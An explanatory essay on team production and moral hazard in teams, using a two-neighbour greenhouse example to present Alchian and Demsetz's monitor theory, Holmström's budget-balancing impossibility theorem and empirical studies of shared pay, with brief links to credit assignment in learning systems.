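# Team production, moral hazard in teams and credit assignment among the components of an agent

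## Teams, hidden effort and credit assignment

In team production, several inputs yield one output that is not a sum of separate outputs. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in firms and partnerships, because team members are hard to motivate. When nobody can see who contributed what, each member may do less than is best for the group. The same problem could arise inside a single agent that has parts, such as a mind with several subagents, a network of learning units or a group of AI agents with one task. A component is any such part whose behaviour affects the joint result.

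Take two neighbours, Ada and Ben, who share a greenhouse. Ada looks after it in the mornings and Ben in the evenings, so neither sees the other at work. In September they sell the tomatoes and learn one number, the price of the whole crop. Careful tending is tedious, and each of them would want £450 to do a summer of it. Careless tending costs them nothing. A lapse in either half of the day spoils much of the work in the other half, so the crop depends on the two of them together:

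| Who tends carefully | Price of the crop | Cost of the work | Price minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | £1,200 | £900 | £300 |
| Only one | £500 | £450 | £50 |
| Neither | £200 | £0 | £200 |

If the crop sells for £500, one of the two was careless. Nothing about the tomatoes shows which.

### The basic terms

Effort is any action that raises joint output and costs the member who takes it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word literally, since the same model fits a lawyer serving a client or a chief executive answering to a board. Joint output is the value of what the members produce together, here the price of the crop. Border (2004), in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, defines the cost of effort as the smallest payment that would make a member willing to exert it, which for careful tending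 is £450. In Border's notation, each member i chooses an effort aᵢ and bears a cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and the team produces x(a₁, …, aₙ).

Efficient effort is the set of effort levels that makes the surplus as large as possible, where

S(a) = x(a₁, …, aₙ) − [v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ)].

In the greenhouse, that means careful work from both, for a surplus of £300. The formula does not depend on who ends up with the money, and Border shows why. Members value money at face value and can transfer it to one another, so whenever the surplus could be larger, some division of the larger surplus leaves every member better off. An efficient arrangement may still be unfair, for example if Ben works hard and Ada keeps nearly all the money.

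A sharing rule states what each member receives at each level of joint output. It balances the budget if the payments always add up to exactly the output. Suppose Ada and Ben split the price equally. If both are careful, each has £600 less £450, or £150. If Ben alone turns careless, he does better, because he receives half of a £500 crop, or £250, and bears no cost. Ada then has £250 less £450, a loss of £200, so she turns careless too. With both careless, each has £100, and neither can gain by being careful alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing only his or her own, and it is the only one under equal shares. Equal shares are one of many budget-balancing rules, and *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) proves a theorem about what such rules can achieve in general.

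Moral hazard is the incentive to do less than is jointly best when one's action is hidden and others bear part of the loss. When Ben becomes careless, the crop loses £700 in value. He saves £450 and bears only half the loss, £350, while Ada bears the other half.

The greenhouse example has so far left out luck. If hail can damage the crop, the members' attitudes to risk start to matter. A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its average payout, so he values £600 for certain the same as an even chance of £1,200 or nothing. Most people prefer the certain £600, and paying them by results motivates them but also exposes them to risk they would rather avoid. Holmström's lecture treats that trade-off as the core of the ordinary problem between one employer and one worker. Risk neutrality removes the trade-off, because a risk-neutral worker can pay the owner a fixed fee, keep everything the work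 yields and so bear the full consequence of his effort. This solution fails when several people work on one crop, since each of them would have to keep all of it, and it is less obvious what should replace it.

### Conflict, hidden action and unknown causes

Ada and Ben have conflicting interests, because each puts in all the effort for their own work, while both benefit from the crop. Their actions are also hidden. And they may not know whether a poor crop came from Ben forgetting the vents, Ada overwatering, or seedlings that were bad from the start. Writers about teams often treat these three problems as one, although each can occur without the others and has its own remedy.

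The word "team" adds to the confusion. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) gives two definitions from the literature. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*, define a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Holmström required only that the members' productive inputs be related. Ada and Ben are a team only by Holmström's definition, so a reassuring result about teams in the older sense may not apply to them.

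Moral hazard requires both conflicting interests and hidden action. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, say more generally that incentive problems arise from conflicting objectives and information that only some parties hold, and disappear if either is missing. If Ada and Ben install a camera in the greenhouse, they will dislike the work as much as before, but they can now agree that whoever neglects it forfeits a share. Holmström (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, calls this a forcing contract and explains that moral hazard arises because people cannot write a contract on actions they cannot observe.

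Now suppose there is no camera, but Ada and Ben are a couple who share their money, and each minds the other's tedium as much as their own. Neither sees the other at work, yet neither gains by slacking when the other is careful, since carelessness would save the household £450 and cost it £700. They still have to coordinate. If Ada expects Ben to be careless, she should be careless too, because the household keeps £200 that way and only £50 if she works alone, so both could remain careless. One conversation would solve this, because neither has any reason to break what they agree. Radner (2018), in an encyclopedia entry on teams, describes the general case, in which decision-makers with common interests and beliefs control different decisions and may act on different information. The theory covers who should know what and who should decide what, and doesn't need to cover how to make people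 do their part.

The conflict also disappears in an extreme case mentioned in Holmström's 1979 article, where effort is no burden to the worker up to some limit he cannot exceed. Hidden action then does no harm, because he gains nothing by stopping short of the limit and so works up to it. This case matters for components that are not people, since whether a component can shirk depends first on whether effort is a burden to it.

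Team members can sometimes infer each other's hidden effort. With only two members and no hail, a careful Ada can work out from a price of £500 that Ben was careless. She cannot prove it, because Ben can make the same claim about her, and a third person who knows only the price cannot tell who is right. Laffont and Martimort class this as a separate information problem, nonverifiability, in which the parties share the facts but no court can observe them. The effect on a sharing rule is much the same as when effort is hidden, since the neighbours can tie payments only to things they can both establish. If a third neighbour also came at weekends, Ada would know only that somebody had been careless, not who.

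Credit assignment is the task of using feedback on a whole to decide how to change its parts or what to pay them. The problem can arise even when nobody has conflicting interests or hides anything. Suppose Ada runs a greenhouse alone, wants only a good crop, and writes down everything she does. If the crop disappoints, she still does not know which of a hundred decisions to change next year.

In machine learning, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the question is usually about time. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give the example of a chess player who loses after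 forty moves and gets only one piece of feedback, though the mistake may have come much earlier. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) separates this temporal problem from the structural problem of finding which internal part was responsible for an error. The standard method for the structural problem is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each connection of a neural network would change the network's error.

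Maisonhaute and colleagues explain that credit assignment is harder with several learning agents because the outcome of one agent's action depends on what the others did. They also observe that a group may do badly when every agent maximises its own reward. These problems occur in the same systems but are distinct, since selfish rewards would still do harm if every agent's effect were known exactly. Even if Ada and Ben knew every figure in the table above, they would still neglect the tomatoes under equal shares.

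Even full knowledge of causes may not settle how much credit each party deserves. *The Problem of Social Cost*, by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), discusses an English case in which a man raised his wall and stacked timber on the roof, after which his neighbour's chimneys smoked into the neighbour's own house. The judges held that the man who lit the fires had caused the nuisance. Coase knew the same facts but argued that both men had caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would stop the smoke. The same problem arises in the greenhouse. If both partners start out working carefully, withdrawing Ada's care loses £700 and withdrawing Ben's loses £700, so their contributions add up to £1,400 even though the crop is worth only £1,200. Credit is also poorly defined in machine learning. According to the 2023 survey, learning systems mostly use estimates of an action's value as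 a stand-in for its influence, and there had been little discussion of how to define credit in exact mathematical terms.

### Bargaining and the cost of measurement

Ada and Ben would both gain from a deal to work carefully and split the proceeds. According to the Coase theorem, people in their position will reach an efficient arrangement if bargaining and enforcement cost nothing, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. In Coase's example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy crops worth 3 dollars. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the steer costs him an extra 3 dollars. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to do without the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. The herd ends up the same size either way. In their survey *The Coase Theorem*, Medema and Zerbe (1998) distinguish the claim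 that the outcome will be efficient from the stronger claim that it will be identical under every assignment of rights. Only efficiency matters for teams. Medema and Zerbe add that nobody has formally proved the theorem, and that the arguments over it concern particular settings and assumptions.

One of those assumptions, that enforcement is free, removes the difficulty Ada and Ben face. Coase's list of the costs of real transactions includes finding a partner, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that the parties keep to its terms. Ada and Ben can negotiate at no cost, but their agreement is worth little unless someone can find out whether each of them kept it, which means measuring who contributed what. Assuming free enforcement therefore means assuming that this measurement is free. Laffont and Martimort accordingly treat the losses from people acting strategically on private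 information as one category of transaction cost. A team can therefore suffer from moral hazard without contradicting the theorem.

Measurement is also worth buying only when it costs less than the surplus it adds. Careful work by both neighbours adds £100 to the surplus they would have if both were careless, so a camera is worth buying at £60 for the summer but not at £150. This follows Coase's own reasoning that people rearrange their affairs only when the gain exceeds the cost of doing so. Neighbours who refuse the £150 camera and grow poor tomatoes could fairly be called efficient, since they are doing as well as the world allows, but this definition makes efficiency very easy to achieve. Medema and Zerbe answer many alleged counterexamples to the Coase theorem in a similar way, by finding a cost or an incomplete right that the theorem had excluded. Their answers keep the theorem correct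 but don't help anyone choose between payment rules. A more useful benchmark for a team is the surplus it could reach if everyone's effort were visible at no cost, which is £300 in the greenhouse. Any shortfall then counts as a loss, and one can ask how much of it a better arrangement would recover.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz based their 1972 theory of the firm on the cost of metering each member's contribution, and the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has since studied credit assignment within a single agent. Metering may not be the only remedy, since paying people on total output alone might still make careful work worthwhile for everyone. Applying this to an agent's components first requires checking, in each case, whether they have costs of their own and whether their actions are hidden from whatever rewards them. If both conditions hold, does the inability to attribute output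 to individual components prevent efficient arrangements among them?

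## Team production and the central monitor

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) asks why people who could trade as equals so often work under a boss. It begins with two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh the load at the end of the day, but no one can tell from the weight how much of the lifting each man did.

They give a mathematical test for team production. If output Z depends on two types of resource, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, the test is whether

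∂²Z/∂Xᵢ∂Xⱼ ≠ 0.

This cross-partial derivative measures how the effect of a little more Xᵢ changes as Xⱼ increases. Their example of a case that fails the test is Z = aXᵢ² + bXⱼ². A little more Xᵢ adds output at the rate 2aXᵢ, however much Xⱼ there is, so the cross-partial is zero and Z splits into two separate outputs. If instead Z = XᵢXⱼ, a little more Xᵢ adds output at the rate Xⱼ, and Z cannot be split this way. The greenhouse passes a rough version of the test, since Ben's care adds £300 to the crop when Ada is careless and £700 when she is careful.

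Team production becomes a problem of organisation when the resources also belong to more than one person. Alchian and Demsetz discuss this condition only briefly, noting that slavery is illegal, that few people would want the risk of buying every asset, and that buying and reselling may cost more than renting. But much of their argument depends on it. If Ada ran the greenhouse with two watering machines, their output would be just as inseparable and she might struggle to tell which one was faulty, but neither machine would gain by doing less.

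The argument requires each input to have a holder who decides how much to supply and bears the burden of supplying it, which isn't quite the same as legal ownership. Slave-owners owned the labour on their plantations but still used overseers, because the people they enslaved felt the exhaustion themselves and could hold back effort. The theory applies to the parts of a single agent only if they meet this condition.

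### Shirking and its remedy

Alchian and Demsetz treat shirking as a choice between ease and income. People value both, so resting isn't wasteful when the rest is worth more to a person than the output lost. Someone who works alone bears that whole loss. In a team, finding out who rested takes resources, so part of the loss falls on the others and everyone rests too much.

Alchian and Demsetz give two reasons why competition for places on the team is not enough to solve this. Suppose Dan sees a poor crop and offers to replace Ben for 40 per cent of the proceeds instead of half. First, Dan would need to know that Ben was the careless one, which is as hard for him to discover as for anyone else. Second, once Dan has the job, he has more reason to shirk than Ben had, because carelessness would still save him £450 but would cost him only £280, against Ben's £350.

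To curb shirking in teams, Alchian and Demsetz propose a specialist monitor who watches people work, estimates what each adds, sets their pay and tells them what to do. They call this metering, which means both measuring and apportioning. Because the monitor could shirk too, they make the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else.

Suppose a third neighbour, Carla, takes on the job, and that watching properly takes time she values at £60. Ada and Ben would notice if she stopped watching but could not prove it. She pays £460 to each partner she sees tending carefully and nothing to a careless one. Careful work then leaves each of them £10 better off than carelessness, whatever the other does. On a flat fee, Carla would have no reason to watch. As residual claimant, she makes £220 if she watches (£1,200 less £920 in wages and £60 for her time) and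 £200 from a neglected greenhouse if she does not, so she watches. Ada and Ben would have had £100 each without her, so she pays them £95 each in advance for the right to the crop. They finish with £105 each and Carla with £30.

Alchian and Demsetz give the monitor five rights, which together define the owner of an ordinary capitalist firm:

- to keep the residual;
- to observe how the members work;
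- to be the one party common to all the members' contracts, so that she can renegotiate with Ben without reopening Ada's terms;
- to change who is on the team;
- to sell these rights, which gives her a reason to care what the team will be worth later.

Essential Scholars' *Firms Exist to Solve Problems* (2023) contrasts this owner with the leader of a student group, who has to get the others to work but cannot dismiss a shirker and gains nothing by catching one.

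The residual also gives Carla a motive to cheat. If she falsely reports that Ben was careless, she saves £460. Holmström's *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1999) analyses monitoring in a similar setting, where a monitor who deals with the same people for years may stay honest to protect their reputation. This incentive is weaker in a team that forms for one summer.

### Inseparable output and hidden effort

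According to Alchian and Demsetz, it is hard to "define or determine" a member's contribution to team production by looking at total output alone. Those are different difficulties. A contribution is hard to define when output is inseparable, and hard to determine when nobody can see what each member did. Either can occur without the other. To see this, compare the greenhouse with two separate plots, one for each neighbour, where a plot yields £600 of tomatoes with care and £100 without:

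| Who tends carefully | One greenhouse | Two plots |
|---|---|---|
| Both | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Only one | £500 | £700 |
| Neither | £200 | £200 |

Suppose everyone can see who is working in the greenhouse. The partners' contributions to its output still can't be separated, but a wage of £460 for careful work gets careful work from both of them, without Carla having to decide how much of the £1,200 Ada produced.

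Suppose nobody sees the work on the two plots, and a carrier tips both harvests into one crate, so that the neighbours learn only the total price. Care adds £500 on one plot whatever happens on the other, so output is now a simple sum and this is not team production by Alchian and Demsetz's definition. Yet under equal shares Ben saves £450 by being careless and loses only £250, half of the £500 lost. Ada has the same incentive, so both are careless and the surplus falls from £300 to £200, as it did in the greenhouse.

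So the incentive problem comes from hidden effort, not from inseparable output alone. Holmström's 1999 essay also models output as a simple sum, y = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the hidden efforts of two workers. Monitoring then means obtaining another measure, z = e₁ + γe₂, where γ is the weight on the second worker's effort. The new measure can strengthen incentives unless γ = 1, when it only repeats the total.

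Inseparability still affects how hard the problem is to fix. The neighbours with two plots can fix it by using a second crate, but that wouldn't help in the greenhouse, so someone has to watch the work itself. Alchian and Demsetz therefore expect a monitored firm only where watching people is an economical way to estimate what they add. A foreman can tell whether a docker is lifting, but someone supervising a lawyer closely enough to judge the work might have to prepare much of the case personally.

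Langlois (1988), in *Economic Change and the Boundaries of the Firm*, objects that this account takes the production technology as given, which he calls a form of technological determinism. Alchian and Demsetz do say that people choose team production only when the extra output covers the cost of organising and disciplining the team, but the objection has some force because people can also redesign the work to make it easier to measure. On the figures above, Ada and Ben should give up the greenhouse, plant two plots and buy another crate.

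### Whether the monitor must be an owner

Ada and Ben could also keep the crop and hire Carla for a wage. A blog post, *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015), raises this possibility and quotes a story from a 1975 footnote by the economist John McManus, who credited it to his colleague Steven Cheung. An American woman on the Yangtze is horrified to see an overseer whipping the men hauling a boat upstream. The captain explains that nothing can be done, because the men own the right to haul boats there and hired the overseer themselves.

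The story is poor evidence. In a 2018 memoir, Cheung writes that his mother told it to him when he was seven and they were wartime refugees travelling by river in Guangxi. He adds that she may have invented it to entertain him, and that he tried to talk McManus out of publishing it. He nevertheless used it in 1983 as his favourite example of team production. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* (2022), traces the story through later retellings. A 2015 article in a leading economics journal changes the American to a titled Englishwoman and the haulers to oarsmen, and puts the passage in quotation marks as though Cheung had written it. Gelman knows of no evidence for the practice beyond the mother's story.

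Even as fiction, the story may not contradict Alchian and Demsetz. *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, interprets their theory as allowing workers to hire a boss just as easily as a boss hires workers. The haulers could recruit an overseer and promise him everything left after their own fixed wages, making him a residual claimant chosen by the workers. The story conflicts with the theory only if the haulers keep the residual and pay him a wage, because someone then has to check that he is doing his job. In a gang of thirty, a hauler who checked on him would do all the work of checking and receive a thirtieth of the benefit.

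Teams can avoid this problem when results reliably show whether the monitor has done her work. Ada and Ben could pay Carla only if the crop sold for £1,200, a price it would not reach unless she had watched them. If hail could also lower the price, a low price would not prove that she had been inattentive. Owning the residual ties a monitor's pay to results, but other contracts can do that too.

Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, asks why joint production and monitoring should require a firm at all. Independent businesses already buy monitoring on the market when they have their dealings audited. Holmström had by then suggested that an owner could also serve to break the budget, so that payments to the team need not add up to its output.

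Cheung's 1983 article also gives the overseer a different job. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Incentives matter but is it true file* (2008), he argues that even perfectly honest haulers would find it too costly to measure each man's effort, and would need an agent to choose another measure they could all accept. That is a reason to appoint a referee, but not to let him whip the haulers. In the memoir, Cheung rejects the idea of shirking, which he had himself proposed in the 1960s, because nobody can observe it and so nobody can test a theory built on it. This is a reasonable worry about most workplaces, but laboratory experimenters can set the cost of effort and record how much effort each person chooses.

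### Authority

Alchian and Demsetz deny that an employer has any special power to give orders. An employer can dismiss a disobedient worker or sue for breach of contract, just as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer or take him to court. On this view, a firm is a set of ordinary contracts that share one party.

Hart replies that the two threats differ greatly in strength. A grocer who loses one small customer still has a shop, but an employer who owns the equipment can shut a worker out of it and give it to someone else. Carla's right to replace Ben therefore gives her much more power if she owns the greenhouse. If Ada and Ben own it, they can ignore her and carry on. Hart also reports the economist Scott Masten's argument that the law treats the two relationships differently, since employees owe duties of loyalty and obedience that independent contractors do not. Hart is unsure how much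 this matters in practice, because employees do leave to start rival firms and courts sometimes hesitate to stop them.

According to Tinel's *What does remain from Alchian and Demsetz' contribution*, economists cite the 1972 paper far more than they use it, and its lasting influence came mainly from a few lines on the employment relation, which contributed to later work on the sources of authority. If Hart is right that bosses exist partly because someone has to control the assets, the fact that most firms have a boss is weaker evidence that teams need a central monitor.

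### Partnerships and cooperatives

Law firms and medical practices often divide the residual among many members. Alchian and Demsetz attribute this to the difficulty of supervising professionals. When watching them work reveals little, a share of the profits may motivate them better than a monitor could. Alchian and Demsetz expect the arrangement to suit small teams, because each member's share shrinks as the team grows. In larger teams, they argue, a monitor who had to share the residual with all the workers would become less diligent, and this loss would exceed the gain from better-motivated workers. If it did not, they say, profit-sharing would be more common in Western countries, where nothing prevents it.

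That inference is weak because workers may lack the money to buy a firm's equipment, or may not want their savings and wages to depend on the same business. Either would keep cooperatives rare even if they motivated people well. Hart explains shared ownership without mentioning shirking. He supposes that a member's skill is productive only with access to a particular asset and to a majority of a management team, whichever people make up that majority. The best arrangement is then for the managers to own the asset in equal shares and decide by majority vote, so that no single owner can demand better terms by threatening to withhold the asset from the others.

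Alchian and Demsetz also predict more shirking in mutual companies, which their customers own, because nobody there can profit by improving the business and selling a stake in it. *On the Economic Efficiency of Organizations*, whose case studies include a mutual life insurer, argues instead that efficiency depends mostly on market structure and on incentives inside the organisation, rather than on who owns it. A partnership can supply some of those incentives without a specialist monitor, because partners often work side by side and can watch one another. When they cannot, only the rule for sharing the proceeds is left to motivate them.

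## Why sharing out the whole output weakens effort

Equal shares fail in the greenhouse, and so does any other rule that always divides the whole price between Ada and Ben, such as giving one of them a larger share or paying Ben a bonus when the crop sells for more than £1,000. To keep Ben careful, the rule must make him lose at least £450 when the price falls from £1,200 to £500, since he saves that much by neglecting the work. Ada could cause the same fall, so she must also lose at least £450. Their losses must then total at least £900, but the crop has lost only £700 in value.

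In 1982 Holmström proved that a large class of teams faces the same shortfall.

### The theorem

A team has n members, where n is more than one, and each can choose any amount of effort from zero upwards. With efforts aᵢ and costs vᵢ(aᵢ) as before, a sharing rule pays member i the amount sᵢ(x) when output is x. The theorem assumes the following:

- Nobody can observe effort, so payments depend only on output.
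- There is a single output, which rises smoothly whenever any member works harder, with constant or diminishing returns.
- Each member's cost also rises smoothly, and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.
- At the efficient effort levels, every member does some work and the surplus is positive.
- Members are risk-neutral and care only about their own money and effort.
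- The members' efforts determine output exactly, with no luck.
- Members choose their efforts once, without seeing what the others choose.
- Payments add up to exactly the output, at every level of output.

Under these conditions, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. The rule can otherwise take any form. It can change payments abruptly when output reaches a target, treat members differently or fine them, since Border allows negative payments.

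### The argument from marginal shares

A member's marginal share, sᵢ′(x), is the part of one extra pound of output that goes to that member. Efficiency requires each member to keep adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it produces:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Members who choose for themselves stop when a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to their own pay:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

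Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so each member has to receive the whole of an extra pound. The marginal shares would then have to add up to 2 in a team of two and 10 in a team of ten, but they add up to 1 because the team has only that one pound to hand out.

Border labels this a "Fake Proof" because it covers only differentiable rules, meaning those whose payments change smoothly with output. Many ordinary pay schemes include jumps. If Ada gets a bonus for reaching the efficient output, her pay has no slope at that point, so the second equation doesn't apply to her. The partners can make her incentive to reach the target as strong as they like. But a balanced budget takes her bonus out of Ben's pay, which drops at the same point, so Ben gains if he works slightly less and output falls just short of the target. This suggests that rules with jumps won't produce efficient effort either,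 but a proof has to rule out every possible rule.

### The general proof

Border's notes fill in the gaps in Holmström's own proof, which uses the same arithmetic as the greenhouse:

1. Suppose that some balanced rule does make the efficient efforts an equilibrium. Call the efficient efforts a* and the output they produce x*.
2. Take a small shortfall in output, ε. Everyone is doing some work, and output rises continuously with each person's effort. So any member j, acting alone, could cut back to some lower effort aⱼ(ε) that brings output down to exactly x* − ε.
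3. In equilibrium nobody gains from such a cut. Each member's pay must therefore fall by at least the cost that he or she would save by causing the shortfall: sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − ε) ≥ vⱼ(a*ⱼ) − vⱼ(aⱼ(ε)).
4. Output is x* − ε whoever made the cut, so the same fall in pay has to deter everyone. Add up the n inequalities. Because the budget balances, the falls in pay on the left total exactly ε, so the savings on the right can total at most ε.
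5. At the efficient efforts, a little more work costs as much as it produces. A member who lowers output by ε therefore saves about ε, and the error becomes negligible compared with ε as the shortfall shrinks. The n savings total about nε, which is more than ε whenever n is greater than 1. This contradicts step 4.

The argument uses only the rule's payments at x* and just below it, so it holds even if the rule has kinks or jumps. In the last step, Border takes the precaution of following the member who saves least. This may be a different person for each size of shortfall, but because the team has finitely many members, at least one must keep recurring as ε shrinks.

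Step 5 requires output to respond smoothly to effort. Suppose that after a single lapse in the greenhouse the crop sold for £200, rather than the £500 in the original example. Under equal shares, a careless partner would lose £500 of income to save effort worth £450, so both would stay careful. Ada and Ben can only be careful or careless, so a lapse can do far more damage than it saves in effort. When people can adjust their effort finely and output responds smoothly, the smallest lapses from efficient effort save almost exactly as much as they destroy, so a member who bears only part of the damage will commit them.

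### How much a team loses

A second example shows the size of the loss. Let output be the sum of the members' efforts, x = a₁ + … + aₙ, and let an effort of a carry a disutility of a²/2, so that each further bit of effort is more tiring than the last. At the margin, effort adds output at a rate of 1 and disutility at a rate of a, so the efficient effort is 1 for everyone. The surplus, output minus total disutility, is then n − n/2 = n/2. Under equal shares, a member receives only 1/n of any added output and so stops at an effort of 1/n. Total output is then 1, total disutility is n × (1/n)²/2 = 1/(2n), and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n).

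| Members | Efficient effort | Effort under equal shares | Efficient surplus | Surplus under equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.95 |

Total output stays at 1 however many people join. Newcomers only spread the same work across more people, which makes it less tiring. Each of ten people would have a surplus of 0.5 working alone, but has only 0.095 in the team.

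We can check the proof with two members. If one cuts effort from 1 to 0.9, output falls by 0.1 and that member saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. To deter both members, a rule must take at least 0.095 from each, or 0.19 in total, even though output has fallen by only 0.1.

In this example, one member's effort does not become more productive when another works harder. The theorem does not need this complementarity, so it covers both team production in Alchian and Demsetz's sense and the two separate plots whose harvests went into one crate. Complementarity can give people a reason to work together, but these ten people have no such reason, so they should keep their outputs separate if they can.

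Unequal shares don't help either. A member with a fixed share of 75 per cent works at 0.75 and a partner with 25 per cent works at 0.25, so output is still 1, but the surplus drops to 0.69 because the harder worker's last efforts are so tiring. More elaborate rules bring no improvement for two members. Iwata shows in *Team production and constant share* that fixed percentages of the output can sustain any effort levels that a balanced rule can. Holmström's theorem follows, because fixed percentages lead to efficient effort only if every member gets 100 per cent.

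Iwata considers what happens if each member does slightly less, so the argument applies only where everyone does some work. But in a team of three or more, one member can stop working and collect whatever the others forfeit if output falls short, in effect becoming an outside claimant. With ten members, the other nine can then work efficiently, for a surplus of 4.5. This is below the efficient surplus of 5, so the theorem still holds, but a balanced team can sometimes do better than it would with equal shares.

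### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only the best outcome. Two members with equal shares still achieve three quarters of the efficient surplus, and a team whose members complement one another may do much better together than apart, even though each slacks a little.

The theorem covers only contracts that hand out exactly what the team produces. A contract that sometimes discards output can sustain efficient effort, and *Joint Production in Teams* shows that some balanced rules can too when output has several measurable dimensions. People who expect to work together for years can also reward and punish one another over time, and *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that repeated play can make efficient effort self-enforcing.

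The argument also assumes that the members are risk neutral. Suppose the two members in the last example agree that if output falls below 2, a coin toss will pick one of them to pay a large fine to the other. The budget still balances. A risk-neutral member who brings output down to 1.9 expects to receive 0.95 instead of 1, however large the fine, because he is as likely to collect it as to pay it. He loses 0.05 on average and saves 0.095 of effort, so he slacks. A risk-averse member also dislikes the gamble itself, so a large enough fine can deter him from slacking.

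Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proves that such a "scapegoat" contract can sustain efficient effort if members are sufficiently risk-averse or can pay sufficiently large fines. Because members fear the gamble, it imposes a loss on each of them that no one else gains, which a balanced rule cannot otherwise do. The contract imposes no loss while everyone works, since the coin toss never happens. Risk aversion, which usually makes it harder to motivate people by results, makes it possible here. But partners might well refuse to sign a contract that could ruin one of them at random, and a single honest accident would trigger the punishment.

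### Evidence from shared pay

Doctors in a group practice often pool some of their fees, so that a doctor who has a slow month still gets paid. Gaynor and Gertler (1995), in *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships*, studied the trade-off between this protection and effort, using data on medical groups that included a rare measure of how much the doctors disliked risk. More risk-averse groups shared more of their revenue, and doctors in groups that shared more put in significantly less effort. An earlier version, their *Moral Hazard And Risk Spreading in Medical Partnerships* (1993), also found that doctors were significantly more productive in smaller groups. It estimated that the efficiency loss from risk aversion was over 10 per cent of gross income for the most risk-averse doctors compared with the least. The doctors got a steadier income in return for some of that loss, so they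 may have thought it worthwhile.

*Economics Group Practice* (1973) also found higher costs and shorter working hours where doctors shared costs and revenue. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) argue that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only joint output, and they find American survey data consistent with this.

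Doctors choose their practices, though, and those who want to work less may prefer to pool their fees. Martin Gaynor and Mark Pauly tried to correct for this in a 1990 study summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist. They used doctors' stated preferences to predict what kind of group each would join, and compared output across the predicted arrangements. Tying pay to a doctor's own work still raised the quantity of services, and larger groups still lowered it. The correction works only if those preferences affect how hard a doctor works solely through the choice of group, which is doubtful.

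An experiment on farm tenancies avoids the problem by assigning shares at random. In *Moral Hazard*, Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019) studied tenants who had all agreed to give their landlord half the crop. The researchers then let some tenants keep 75 per cent. To test whether extra income or risk would change how people farmed, they gave others 50 per cent plus a lump sum, which was fixed for some and depended on chance for the rest. The trial covered 194 villages, with 228 farmers in the first season and 192 in the second, according to its registration. Tenants who kept 75 per cent produced 60 per cent more than those who kept half, while the extra income and risk had little effect.

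The experiment tests the step on which the theorem depends, that people work less when others take a share of what they add, although a tenant and a landlord are not a team in the theorem's sense because only the tenant works the land. In the second example above, raising a member's share from 50 to 75 per cent would raise that member's output by 50 per cent. The experiment's figure of 60 per cent is close to this partly by luck, because the tenants did more than work harder. Bocconi University's *Field experiment finds simple change could boost agricultural productivity 60* attributes half the gain to inputs, including 120 per cent more fertiliser, and half to riskier and more profitable crops.

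The experiment also shows why an inefficient share can persist. For every 100 units of crop grown under the old terms, each side received 50. Under the new terms, the same land yielded 160, of which the tenant received 120 and the landlord 40. The tenant could have compensated the landlord for the lost 10 units and still had 60 more than before, not counting the extra work and fertiliser. But a poor tenant may be unable to pay in advance, and a landlord has little reason to accept a promise to pay later.

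Team bonuses can work even when they dilute each person's reward. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, in *Team Incentives and Performance*, tested one in a retail chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees, or about seven to a shop. The firm, which did not measure individual performance, offered bonuses to shop teams that beat their sales targets. Sales rose by about 3 per cent and wages by 2.3 per cent, so workers responded to a reward that depended partly on about six colleagues. This doesn't test the theorem, because the workers received only a bonus and the firm kept the rest of the sales.

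*Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) reports the result that is hardest to explain with a simple theory of free riding. The study followed a garment plant for three years as it moved from paying workers for their own pieces to paying groups for theirs. The new system cut each worker's share of what he or she added, which on its own would predict lower productivity, yet productivity rose by 14 per cent on average. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares a team with the same team working efficiently, whereas the plant changed from individual work to teamwork as well as changing the pay. The gains were largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined, so the first teams may not have been typical.

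Members may also care about one another's pay, contrary to the theorem's assumption. In two field experiments on team pay, Babcock, Bedard and colleagues, in *Letting Down the Team*, found that people chose their effort as if an extra dollar for a teammate were worth two thirds of a dollar to themselves in one study and two dollars in the other. In the example with two members and equal shares, the lower figure would raise effort from 0.5 to 0.83 and the surplus from 0.75 to 0.97, close to the efficient surplus of 1. The higher figure would raise effort to 1.5, well above the efficient level, and the surplus would be 0.75, the same as if both members cared only about themselves.

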